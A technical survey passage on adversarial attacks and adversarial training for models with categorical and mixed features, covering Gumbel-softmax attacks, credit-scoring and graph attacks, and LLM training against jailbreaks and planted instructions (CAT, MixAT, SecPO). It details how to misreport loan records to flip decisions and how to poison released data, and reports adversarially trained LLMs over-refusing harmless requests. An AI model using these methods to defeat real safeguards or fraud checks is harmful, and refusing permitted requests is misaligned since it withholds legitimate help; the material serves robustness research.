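This explanation is inferred from the formula. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not report it, and their code may differ from the formula they printed. Two of their results fit it. Training with single-bit ascent gave the network no more distinct malicious examples than ordinary training did, which would happen if the search often returned the original file. The resulting network also withstood single-bit ascent but almost no other attack. The greedy search described earlier avoids the problem because it scores only permitted flips.

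### Searching over probabilities

A tester can treat relaxed values as probabilities from the start instead of rounding them at the end. Each discrete feature gets a probability for every permitted value, and the search adjusts these probabilities to raise the model's average loss on inputs drawn from them. Every input drawn contains only permitted values but may still break a rule that links features.

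This also corrects the slope error described earlier, at least in principle. Suppose a binary feature is 1 with probability p, independently of the other features. Let F₁ be the average of F over the other features when this one is 1, and F₀ the average when it is 0. The overall average is then

pF₁ + (1 − p)F₀, and its derivative with respect to p is F₁ − F₀.

The derivative equals the average effect of the flip, even for a curve such as s(10x − 5), where the ordinary gradient was far too low. The method can also find flips that work only together. For example, the average of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is p₁p₂. If both probabilities start at 0.1, both derivatives are 0.1, so the search raises both.

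Computing the exact average would require running the model on every combination of values, so these methods estimate the gradient from random draws. A draw jumps from one category to another and has no useful derivative with respect to the probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax, also known as the Concrete distribution, replaces it with a smooth approximation. If π_j is the probability of category j, the relaxed one-hot row has the entries

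y_j = exp((log π_j + n_j)/τ) / Σ_l exp((log π_l + n_l)/τ).

The noise n_j equals −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each category. The category with the largest value of log π_j + n_j is an exact draw from the probabilities. The formula gives that category the largest share of the row, and lowering the temperature τ increases that share. Suppose A has a probability of 0.7 and C a probability of 0.3, and the noise is 0 for A and 1.2 for C. C is then drawn, with a share of 0.59 at τ = 1 and 0.97 at τ = 0.1.

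Raising the temperature makes the gradient estimates less erratic but moves the relaxed rows further from valid ones. The gradients are then computed at inputs that cannot exist, so some of the slope error returns.

### The Greedy and Gumbel attacks

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* applies this idea to text and compares it with a search that uses no gradients. Both attacks choose k features to change and then their new values.

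Greedy Attack blanks out each feature in turn and measures how much this lowers the model's confidence in its original answer. It then goes through the k features with the largest effects one at a time, trying every permitted replacement and keeping the most damaging one. With d features and m replacements for each, this takes about d + km model runs. Changing five words in a 400-word review, with 500 possible replacements for each, takes about 2,900 runs.

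Gumbel Attack does this work during training. It trains one network to estimate the probability that each feature is worth changing, and a second to assign a probability to each possible replacement. Both networks learn from a collection of texts, using Gumbel-softmax samples to pass gradients back from the target model. For a new text, the attack selects the k most probable features and swaps in the most probable replacement for each, without running the target model. The networks can also learn from Greedy Attack's scores, which requires only the target model's outputs.

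The researchers attacked a convolutional network that classifies film reviews, a recurrent network that sorts questions into ten topics, and a character-level network that sorts news into four. Greedy Attack was the strongest method on all three. Changing five characters left the news classifier no better than random guessing. Gumbel Attack was fast, even including training time, but less reliable. On the question classifier, it did worse than a method that selects words by the size of their gradient and replaces them by matching signs.

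On the film reviews, changing two words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 75 percentage points under Greedy Attack and by 25 under Gumbel Attack. But Gumbel Attack's changes carried over better to other models. On the reviews, Greedy Attack was less effective on networks it had not been designed for, while Gumbel Attack worked about as well as before.

Some of these successes are not model errors, because the attack changed the meaning of the text. For the two word-based models, the attacks drew replacements from the 500 most frequent words without any requirement to preserve meaning, and one attack changed "subtle" to "worst" in a positive review. People classified the altered reviews less accurately than the originals, by 10.5 percentage points for Greedy Attack and 7.5 points for Gumbel Attack. The character changes hardly affected people's answers, so the result for the news classifier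 is better evidence of a weakness in the model.

### The Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, optimise a separate set of probabilities for each input instead of training a network to produce them. Their goal is to

maximise the average loss of x′ drawn from π, subject to Pr(x′ differs from x in e or more features) ≤ δ,

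where π is the full set of probabilities, e the flip budget and δ a small tolerance. The condition has no usable gradient, so they replace it with a penalty. If q_i is the probability that feature i keeps its original value, the penalty applies when

−log q₁ − log q₂ − … − log q_d

exceeds a limit ζ.

The limit ζ applies to the penalty sum, which adds −log q_i over the features, while the expected number of changed features is the sum of 1 − q_i. Since −log q_i is never smaller than 1 − q_i, keeping the penalty sum below ζ also keeps the expected number of changes below ζ, and the chance of e or more changes is at most ζ/e. The two measures are close when q_i is near 1 but far apart for a feature that almost certainly changes. At q_i = 0.01, a feature adds 0.99 to the expected number of changes but 4.6 to the penalty sum, so a limit that looks generous can discourage near-certain flips.

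Xu and colleagues deal with this by trying several values of ζ. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose starting probabilities and a value of ζ.
2. Draw several relaxed inputs with the Gumbel-softmax and average their gradients with respect to the probabilities.
3. Move the probabilities up this gradient, with the penalty subtracted, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Draw 100 inputs from the final probabilities. The attack succeeds if any of them stays within the flip budget and changes the model's answer.
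5. If none succeeds, try another value of ζ.

After each step, the printed algorithm mistakenly replaces every unnormalised probability with the larger of its value and the upper limit C. An implementation should take the smaller of the two to keep the values within the stated range.

The researchers compared their attack with several searches. One measures the effect of each possible change to a single feature, selects as many of the most influential features as the budget allows, and then tries every combination of values for them. On their intrusion-detection data, with 20 features and 1,103 categories each, the first stage takes 22,060 model runs. The second takes 1.2 million when two features may change and about 10¹⁵ when five may. Two greedy searches avoid this growth by choosing the new values one feature at a time. One selects the features by measuring exact effects, and the other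 uses the size of the gradient. The table gives success rates and average running times.

| Data and budget | All combinations | Greedy, exact selection | Greedy, gradient selection | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, 2 flips | 81.2%, 2,028 s | 71.3%, 38 s | 63.7%, 2.0 s | 80.5%, 14 s |
| Intrusion detection, 5 flips | over 10 hours | 91.2%, 43 s | 82.4%, 4.6 s | 96.6%, 15 s |
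| News articles, 4 flips | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 74.5%, 16 s | 67.5%, 0.6 s | 84.7%, 18 s |
| Gene sequences, 5 flips | 92.6%, 8.3 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s | 80.5%, 0.04 s | 92.9%, 3.0 s |

The probabilistic attack matched or beat the combination search, and its running time hardly depends on the budget. Its advantage is greatest when features have many categories. For the gene sequences, which have only five values per feature, trying all combinations took 8.3 seconds and worked almost as well.

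Part of the probabilistic attack's lead over the combination search may come from how the experiment counted successes. With a budget of one flip, the combination search tries every permitted replacement, yet the probabilistic attack succeeded more often on the news articles, by 46.3% to 41.2%. The search keeps the replacement with the highest loss, which, with four classes, does not always change the model's answer. The probabilistic attack can succeed with any of its 100 draws for each value of ζ. A fairer comparison would let the search stop at any replacement that fools the model.

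The attack produces examples in batches, which makes it practical for adversarial training. On the news data, the network's error rate under HotFlip was 79.7% after ordinary training, 60.1% after training on HotFlip examples, and 45.4% after training on examples from the probabilistic attack. The error rate on unaltered text rose from 8.7% to 14.0% with HotFlip training and to 14.6% with training on the probabilistic attack.

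The same study tested training on perturbed word embeddings without rounding them back to words. On film reviews, a recurrent network trained this way had an error rate of 79.7% under the combination search, compared with 37.3% for the probabilistic method. Its error rate on unaltered reviews was 32.5%, about twice that of ordinary training. A method that kept perturbations within mixtures of synonyms' embeddings had error rates of 34.7% under attack and 17.8% without one. These results suggest that training works better when perturbations resemble real word replacements.

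### Perturbed embeddings in language models

Large language models turn each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into an embedding. Researchers who perturb these embeddings often don't round them back to tokens.

Rounding a small perturbation usually gives back the original text. If the nearest other token is at a distance D, an embedding moved by less than D/2 is still closest to its own token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that perturbations changed the embeddings substantially, but the closest tokens were still the original ones. Larger perturbations do not solve the problem, because rounding an optimised embedding to the nearest tokens may remove its effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that the rounding error is often large enough to make the attack fail.

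A successful embedding attack therefore does not show that any text would have the same effect. Embedding attacks can still be useful in training, where the aim is to make the model robust with little compute. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether models trained against perturbed embeddings also resist text attacks that try to make them comply with harmful requests.

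One adversarial training method takes ten sign steps on the embeddings of each harmful request and trains the model to refuse it anyway. The steps can move each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding size. Rounding can therefore change a token only if another token lies within 10% to 20% of that size, so most of the training examples probably correspond to no new text.

The embedding attack needs 10 forward and 10 backward passes per example, while R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial text during training, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, which matches the total for CAPO, one of their two methods. On the same type of processor, one training update took 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack and 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2.

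Robustness carried over to text, but unevenly. On the Zephyr model, the paper's other method, CAT, reduced the success rate of one automated text attack to 10%, compared with 40% for R2D2. On two other models, the same attack still often succeeded after CAT training. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests. Fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gains depended on the perturbations.

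The researchers also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack, and suggest substituting the first for the second because it takes less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all variants of one model. The robustness tests used 40 harmful requests, so each request's outcome changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

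### Combining embedding and text perturbations

*MixAT* (2025) tested such models against a wider range of text attacks. Its main measure is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds, a stricter test than the success rate of any single attack. The paper's own method applies embedding perturbations to reworded requests as well as to the originals. In mathematical terms, the training examples are

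E(x′) + δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ e,

where E turns text into embeddings and x′ is either the original request or a rewording. The rewording makes a large jump to another valid text, and the gradient then explores the area around it. By default, half of the training batches use reworded requests. The table shows the worst-case success rates.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
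| No additional training | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Reworded text only | 77.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Both combined (MixAT) | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% |

The rate for Zephyr is 12.5% in the paper's text but 15.0% in its results table. By both figures, the combination was far more robust than either part alone. How the two were combined mattered less. Training Zephyr on embedding perturbations and reworded text in separate batches gave a rate of 22.5%. Adding some examples from a token-level search to the combined method lowered the rate to 7.5%.

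Some of the individual figures are unstable. When the researchers attacked the same CAT model three times, the worst-case rates were 70%, 40% and 55%, while the MixAT model's were 12.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%. The difference between the two methods is well outside this variation. It also appeared in a test on 240 requests that left out the most resource-intensive attack, where the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

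Training Zephyr with *MixAT* took four hours on two processors and cost about $11. CAT cost about $20, mainly because it ran for 760 steps instead of 300, and R2D2 cost about $192. Including the token-level search examples raised the cost of *MixAT* to about $80.

The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On 250 requests designed to detect this, Llama3 complied with 98.0% before training, 48.4% after CAT and 40.0% after *MixAT*. Zephyr's compliance fell less, from 98.8% to 74.0% with *MixAT*, but ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% across repeated training runs. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, so testers should report compliance with harmless requests alongside robustness.

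Recent work does not settle how well training on embeddings protects against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why it can help. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to ignore instructions planted in the text they process, found no benefit from embedding training. Six versions of it left attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.8% for training on a fixed set of adversarial texts. The researchers used text attacks in the rest of their experiments, partly because real attackers in their setting can supply only text.

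## Inputs with both kinds of feature

A loan record has an income field that can change by a few euros and a guarantor field that can only be 0 or 1. An applicant who misreports both may get past a model that withstands either change alone. Testing for this requires limits suited to each kind of feature and a search that changes both kinds together.

### Why one distance does not work

Changing a category always moves the input an L2 distance of about 1.41, and flipping a binary feature moves it a distance of 1, but the tester can choose how small to make a numeric change.

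Suppose the tester sets a single L2 budget for the whole loan record. Any budget below 1 rules out every flip, so the test covers only the debt ratio and income. A budget of 1.41 allows one change of category, but it is too large to limit the two continuous features in practice. The applicant's longest possible move in those features, from a debt ratio of 0.5 to 0 and an income of 0.4 to 1, is only 0.78 long.

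An L∞ budget below 1 forbids flips, and a budget of 1 allows any change to any feature. Under an L0 budget, a one-euro change in income counts the same as a change of category.

The tester could scale down the discrete columns so that a flip is as short as, say, a change of 0.1 in income. If the tester can estimate how much effort or money each change would take an attacker, a single limit on the total for both kinds of feature is reasonable, but otherwise the choice of scale is arbitrary.

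Some graph attacks use a single budget for changes to features and edges. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives Nettack's budget as the sum of the absolute changes in all node features plus the number of edges flipped. With binary features, this sum is the total number of flips. With continuous features scaled from 0 to 1, one unit of budget would allow either a single move across the whole range or a hundred moves of 0.01. Li and colleagues note that continuous features are hard to fit into a whole-number budget.

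### Separate budgets

The alternative is to give each continuous feature its own radius e_j and set one limit k on the number of flips. Features that must stay fixed get no budget at all. As long as no rule links the features, neither limit affects the other, and the largest predicted gain in loss is the sum of two parts:

(sum of e_j|g_j| over the continuous features) + (sum of the k highest positive flip scores).

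To a first-order estimate, the best perturbation is therefore the full sign step together with the k best flips.

Suppose the loan applicant's past default and category are fixed, each continuous feature may move by 0.1, and the tester allows one flip. Then the guarantor is the only discrete feature that can change.

| Change | u | v | c | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | reject |
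| Sign step only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | reject |
| Guarantor only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | reject |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | accept |

This model would have passed separate tests of its continuous and discrete features. The sign step lowers the score by 0.35 and the flip lowers it by 0.6. Each is less than 0.7, so neither reverses the decision alone, but together they lower the score by 0.95, which does. Because the score is linear, the sum can also serve as a joint certificate, a proof that covers both kinds of change. If the sum were below 0.7, no permitted combination could reverse the decision.

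The flip also reduces the numeric change the applicant needs. Reversing the decision takes a radius of 0.2 without a guarantor and 0.1/3.5, or about 0.029, with one. If income runs from 0 to 100,000 euros, the required overstatement falls from 20,000 euros to about 2,900, with a matching change in the debt ratio. A tester can show this effect by reporting the smallest successful radius for each number of flips.

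### Alternating sign steps and flips

In a neural network, changing one kind of feature can alter the effect of changing the other. Suppose the loan model counted a guarantor only when income was above 0.4, with the term −6c·max(0, v − 0.4) in place of −0.6c. At the applicant's income of 0.4, adding a guarantor would change nothing, so the flip score would be 0. After a sign step raised income to 0.5, the same flip would lower the model's score by 0.6. A tester who made all the flips before the sign step would therefore miss this one.

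A flip can also reverse the best direction for a continuous feature. The term u(1 − 2c) rises with u when c is 0 and falls with u when c is 1. If the tester takes the sign step first and flips c last, u ends up at the wrong end of its permitted interval.

The search should therefore alternate between the two:

1. List the features that must stay fixed. Give them a radius of 0 and remove their flips from the candidates.
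2. Set a radius for every other continuous feature and a limit on the number of flips.
3. Take several sign steps on the continuous features while holding the discrete ones still. Return any value that passes its limit to that limit.
4. Recompute the gradient, score the permitted flips and run the model on the most promising ones.
5. Make the best flip if it raises the loss.
6. Repair any rule that the changes have broken.
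7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the model gives a wrong answer or no further change raises the loss.
8. Round and repair the final record, check it against every limit and run the model on it again.

After a flip, a continuous feature may have to cross its whole interval. With steps of e_j/4, this takes eight steps, so the tester should allow at least that many between flips.

Step 5 can reject a good flip because the continuous features are still at values that suit the old discrete ones. Take the function u(1 − 2c) + 0.05c, with u between −0.1 and 0.1. When c = 0, the function reaches its maximum of 0.1 at u = 0.1. Flipping c to 1 there lowers the function to −0.05, so the search rejects the flip. But if u then moved to −0.1, the function would reach 0.15.

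To avoid this, the tester can take a few sign steps after each shortlisted flip before comparing the results. With 20 candidates and eight steps each, that takes 160 gradient computations for every flip made. Restarting the search from random sets of permitted flips can also find such combinations.

If the discrete features have few combinations, the tester can run projected gradient descent on the continuous features for each combination. The loan model has 12 combinations, so 40 steps for each would take 480 gradient computations.

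### Repairing broken constraints

Dyrmishi and colleagues list three ways to respect rules that link features: build the rules into the search, check each record against them, or project the record back onto the permitted set afterwards. The choice of method can change the test result.

In the loan model, the debt ratio and income are linked if the lender calculates one from the other. Suppose the debt ratio is total debt divided by income, and income again runs up to 100,000 euros. The applicant earns 40,000 euros and owes 20,000. The sign step takes the ratio to 0.4 and income to 50,000 euros. These values happen to give the same debt of 20,000 euros, so an applicant could produce both changes by overstating income by 10,000 euros.

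Other radii break the rule. If the ratio may change by 0.05 and income by 0.2, the sign step gives a ratio of 0.45 and an income of 60,000 euros. The implied debt is now 27,000 euros. If the lender has verified the debt of 20,000, this record is impossible. The tester could repair it in two ways:

- Keep the new income and recalculate the ratio as 0.333. The score falls to 0.067, but the ratio has moved by more than its radius.
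- Keep the ratio within its radius, which limits income to about 44,400 euros. The score is then 0.533.

The unrepaired record has a score of 0.3, between the two. The first repair is more realistic because the lender calculates the ratio. The applicant controls only the income figure, so only that figure needs a radius.

Building the rule into the search avoids the repair. The tester replaces u with 0.2/v in the score and lets only v change. At v = 0.4, the slope of the score with respect to income is then

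−1.5 − 0.4/v² = −4,

compared with −1.5 when the debt ratio stays fixed. An increase of 0.1 in income should lower the score by 0.4 according to the first-order estimate, and it actually lowers it by 0.35.

A flip can also break the rules for a valid record. For example, adding a guarantor may require the record to include the guarantor's income. The tester should then score and make the two changes together, because either one alone would produce an invalid record.

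A third option is to throw out invalid records. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the benchmark TabularBench filters out adversarial examples that break constraints. Filtering keeps impossible inputs out of the results, but it can overstate a model's robustness if a small repair would have turned a discarded record into a successful attack.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses CaFA, which mines such rules from data, to keep its attacks valid on the tabular datasets Adult, Phishing and Bank Marketing. The paper describes the attack budget as an L∞ radius, which is hard to interpret for records with categorical features without a separate limit on how many categories may change.

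A record that satisfies every formal rule may still look suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a slightly higher income that no longer fits the applicant's employment status or declared expenses.

### Gradient masks in credit scoring

A tester can hold features fixed by multiplying each gradient entry by a mask value m_j, which is 1 if the feature may change and 0 if it may not. The sign of 0 is 0, so a sign step does not change the fixed features. If the attack starts from a random offset, the offset must be multiplied by the same mask, or it will change the fixed features before the first step.

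In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used a mask on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer to predict which borrowers would repay. The mask allowed changes to four numbers that an applicant might manipulate: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and the share of revolving credit in use. It also allowed changes to two categorical features, the loan's purpose and the postcode.

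The gradient attacks changed only the four numeric features. The mask also covered the categorical columns, which prevented fractional one-hot values but also kept the attacks from changing a category. In the loan example, the same mask would hold the guarantor fixed, so the attack would stop at a score of 0.35 and the model would pass.

Categories changed only in a test with random noise, which set some of the permitted numbers to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories for others in the same one-hot row. Because the swaps were random, the test shows what might happen with carelessly entered or corrupted data, but not what an applicant could achieve by choosing the best category.

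FGSM and PGD used a radius of 0.1 after scaling, and PGD took 40 steps of 0.01. DeepFool has no fixed radius and repeatedly moves the input towards the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation of the model. The table shows the share of defaulting loans that each model still identified.

| Model | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
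| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |

FGSM gave almost the same results as PGD. This is expected for logistic regression, because a single sign step is already the worst change within the radius of 0.1. DeepFool's larger effect on that model must therefore come from moving some features by more than 0.1, so the DeepFool and PGD columns are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

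Measured robustness was much higher with the mask. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one. In tuning runs without a mask, PGD with the same radius lowered the AUC to 0.74. With the mask, the AUC stayed between 0.862 and 0.872, compared with 0.901 to 0.905 without an attack.

Niewzwaag and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered records. The next table gives the transformer's AUC.

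| Training | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Random noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All attacks mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The transformer trained on FGSM examples did better under a PGD attack than on unaltered records, which is a warning sign because an attack should not make a model more accurate. The attack was designed to make defaulting loans look safe. The model correctly identified the same share of repaid loans with and without it, which suggests that the attack left those loans unchanged. The model could then identify defaults by the shift of 0.1 in their four numbers. Niewzwaag and colleagues also attribute the improvement partly to models learning to recognise this fixed shift. An attacker who used a different step size might avoid detection,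 so the figure of 0.980 is weak evidence of robustness.

Training on FGSM examples gave no protection against the random noise. The noise both changes categories and pushes numbers to extremes, so this result does not show which change caused the failure. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even protection, and the researchers found the same general pattern on loans from a second platform, Prosper.

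### Sign steps and checked flips in MUGEN

*MUGEN* uses sign steps for continuous features and flips for categorical ones, but for a different purpose from the attacks above. It alters graph data before its owner releases it, so that models trained on the released data perform badly on unaltered data. The changes lower the training objective, so a model can easily fit the altered data by learning an artificial pattern, and it fails when that pattern is absent.

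The method alternates between training a graph network on the altered data and improving the alterations while the network stays fixed. Its objective can include the network's loss on several tasks, and always includes a term that compares the spread within each class with the distance between class averages. Lowering this term makes the classes compact and far apart, which gives the network an easy pattern to learn.

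For continuous features, the method takes sign steps and clips each feature to its own radius,

e_j = ρσ_j,

where σ_j is the feature's standard deviation in the training data and ρ is usually 0.2. This rule is less sensitive to a single extreme value than scaling by the full range. In the Lending Club data, before any cleaning, the median income is 64,000 dollars and the highest is about 8.7 million. A radius of 0.1 of the range would be about 870,000 dollars, while 0.2 standard deviations would be about 12,300. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, so their actual radius depends on where they drew that line.

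For categorical features, each node has one category. The number of flips per graph is limited to the smaller of a tenth of the number of edges and 0.05 times the square of the number of nodes. A molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds could have at most two atoms changed.

For each graph in the batch, the search picks the change with the best flip score, if that change is expected to lower the objective. It then computes the exact objective with all of these changes made together, and with each of the most promising ones made alone. It keeps the best result only if it has a lower objective than the current data.

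The search for flips therefore never makes the objective worse for the current network. But the network changes at the next training step, so the final data may not be harder to learn from.

The earlier method that *MUGEN* replaces uses a relaxation. It samples categories from adjustable probabilities and then enforces the flip budget. On MUTAG, a collection of small molecules, 49.4% of the sampled batch updates made the objective worse. Enforcing the budget can discard some of the sampled changes, in addition to the usual loss from rounding.

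A comparison on MUTAG changed only the search method and kept the flip budget the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method removed, compared with training on unaltered data and on randomly flipped data.

| Network | Checked flips, vs unaltered | Relaxation, vs unaltered | Checked flips, vs random | Relaxation, vs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 23.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
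| GCN | 20.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GIN | 21.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 25.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 11.7 |

The checked flips did more damage on all four networks. On GCN and GIN, the relaxation was barely better than random flipping. However, the test is small. Single-run accuracies on MUTAG differ in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 test graphs, so a 6.7-point gap averaged over three runs would be only about four graphs in total. The 15-point advantage on GIN is more convincing.

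The full method lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 22 to 34 points for graph classification on MUTAG and by 29 to 51 points on ENZYMES, a collection of protein graphs with continuous features. For node classification on ENZYMES, it lowered the score by only one or two points.

Only MUTAG had categorical features, and none of the five datasets had both kinds. The results support checking flips exactly, but they don't show whether alternating flips with sign steps finds combinations that separate searches would miss.

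The choice of method depends on how a feature is encoded. In the Cora citation network, GAIM flips word features between 0 and 1, while *MUGEN* changes them by small continuous amounts. If the released data can only mark a word as present or absent, *MUGEN*'s changes would be easy to spot and would disappear after rounding.

### Attributes of graph nodes

Li and colleagues suggest a similar division for SGA, their attack on graph networks. The attacker would add or remove binary node features according to the gradient and use ordinary gradient ascent on continuous ones. They did not test either method, since their experiments changed only edges.

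*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on both continuous and discrete attributes. The attacker adds one new node to a graph, such as a fake account on a social network, and leaves the existing nodes and edges alone. The new node has no original values, so its attributes can't be limited to a radius around them. They must instead resemble those of existing nodes. Continuous attributes must stay between the smallest and largest existing values, and only a limited number of binary attributes can be 1.

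Their method, G-NIA, trains one network to produce the new node's attributes and another to choose its edges. Existing nodes supply the training examples. For a continuous attribute, it turns the first network's output h into a permitted value, which amounts to

a = min + (max − min)/(1 + exp(−h)).

Every value of h gives a valid attribute, so the method needs no clipping.

For binary attributes, the method applies the Gumbel-softmax k times. Each pass gives one attribute the most weight, and a mask then keeps the next pass from choosing it. The sum of the outputs is close to a row with k ones. The entries can be fractional during training, but at test time the method sets them to exactly 0 or 1.

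The second network uses the new attributes when it chooses the edges. On graphs with continuous attributes, G-NIA therefore combines continuous changes with a discrete choice in a single attack. It generates the attributes before the edges but trains both networks on the same objective, which rewards making the target model score a wrong class above the correct one.

The researchers used samples of about 10,000 nodes from Reddit, a discussion site, and from a network of products that people bought together. Both have continuous attributes. Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 nodes, has 3,703 binary attributes. By adding one node and one edge, G-NIA caused a graph convolutional network to misclassify 99.90% of target nodes on Reddit and 98.76% on the product network.

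They then tested the attack on two other types of network, GAT and APPNP, using only a surrogate model to create the new nodes. The table gives the share of target nodes misclassified under this attack and under AFGSM, an earlier attack designed for binary attributes.

| Target network and attack | Reddit | Products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, no attack | 8.45% | 24.34% | 21.09% |
| GAT, AFGSM | 45.83% | 74.85% | 38.63% |
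| GAT, G-NIA | 94.60% | 95.00% | 36.49% |
| APPNP, no attack | 6.65% | 18.58% | 19.91% |
| APPNP, AFGSM | 33.38% | 67.65% | 30.09% |
| APPNP, G-NIA | 99.85% | 99.14% | 28.91% |

G-NIA was far stronger on continuous attributes and slightly weaker on binary ones. Part of its lead on the first two graphs may come from how the researchers adapted AFGSM. Their version set every continuous attribute with a positive gradient to 1, as if it were binary.

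The attack budgets differ too much for the table to show that continuous attributes are inherently easier to attack. On Reddit, the attacker could set all 602 attributes to any values within their existing ranges. On Citeseer, the new node could have only as many words as an average paper.

Tao and colleagues also tried a slower attack that searches separately for each target's best attributes and edge. On Citeseer, it succeeded on 94.98% of nodes when the new node could have as many words as the longest existing entry, but on 86.97% when it could have only the average number. They attribute the difference to the word limit.

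## Checking the perturbed inputs and the strength of the test

An attack on mixed records gives the tester a set of altered records and a success rate. Counting altered records that could never exist inflates this rate, while a weak search lowers it by missing errors that a better search would have found.

### Validity

An altered record counts as a success only if it belongs to the feasible set. The tester should check that:

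1. Every fixed feature still has its original value.
2. Every value lies within its permitted range.
3. Every count is a whole number.
4. Every one-hot entry is 0 or 1, and each field has exactly one 1.
5. Every relation between fields holds.
6. The record is within both budgets, measured from the original record.

These checks come after rounding and repair, because either step can push a feature past its limit or restore the original decision. A simple safeguard, which rules out fractional categories, is to turn the altered input back into an ordinary record, with amounts in euros and named categories, then encode it again and run the model on it.

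Some encodings drop one column per field and represent the dropped category with a row of zeros. Silva and colleagues treat every such row as invalid because their tool can't distinguish a dropped category from an error. A tester using such an encoding should restore the dropped column before running the fourth check.

Their experiment shows how much invalid records can distort a result. They attacked CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, which detected network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. They used Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, two methods from image research that need only the model's predictions. Without constraints, HopSkipJump treated the one-hot columns for the connection's state as ordinary numbers and raised them as high as 247,739.

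The constrained versions run the same search, then round whole-number features to the nearest integer and keep only the largest entry in each one-hot row. The table gives the share of 1,000 predictions that each attack changed.

| Attack | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| A2PM, designed for tabular data | – | 89.2% |

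A2PM respected the constraints and changed 89.2% of the predictions, so the lower figures in the last column do not show that the model resists valid attacks. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump searched among impossible records, and many of their successful attacks failed once the tool corrected the records at the end. A search that respects the constraints at every step is a better test, and Silva and colleagues plan to adapt the methods this way.

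Their tool also gives less weight to successes that are far from the original record. Changing a category adds 2 to the distance, and the limit for full weight is twice the number of categorical fields plus a small allowance for the numerical fields, so a record can receive full weight even if every category has changed. The typical distance for constrained HopSkipJump was 4.0, which corresponds to changing both categories. If only one flip were allowed, many of its successes would not count.

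Leaving out invalid records also distorts the results. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, a neural network classified 87.8% of the Bank Marketing records correctly before the CaFA attack and 90.3% afterwards. Accuracy probably rose because each figure covers only the records that met the constraints at that stage, so the two figures describe different groups. The tester should start from a fixed set of correctly classified records and count an attack as failed if it produces no valid record. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, success rate and accuracy under attack add up to 100% only if the attack starts from correctly classified inputs.

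### Plausibility

A valid record can still look suspicious, but few studies test for this. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 23 focus on whether the altered records are feasible, but only one explicitly examines whether they are plausible.

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, propose a measure that counts only successes that stay within the data's distribution:

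in-distribution success rate = success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

To find outliers, they train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the record from them. They count an altered record as an outlier if its compressed form is too far from those of the training records.

Their own attack changes the compressed numbers instead of the record. It uses gradient steps to look for a small change that makes the model misclassify the record the decoder rebuilds. The decoder outputs the most probable category for each field, so the rebuilt record never contains a fractional category.

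The table shows their results for a standard neural network. Each cell gives the success rate, then the in-distribution success rate.

| Data | FGSM | PGD | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8%, 20.8% | 95.8%, 20.8% | 51.0%, 42.6% |
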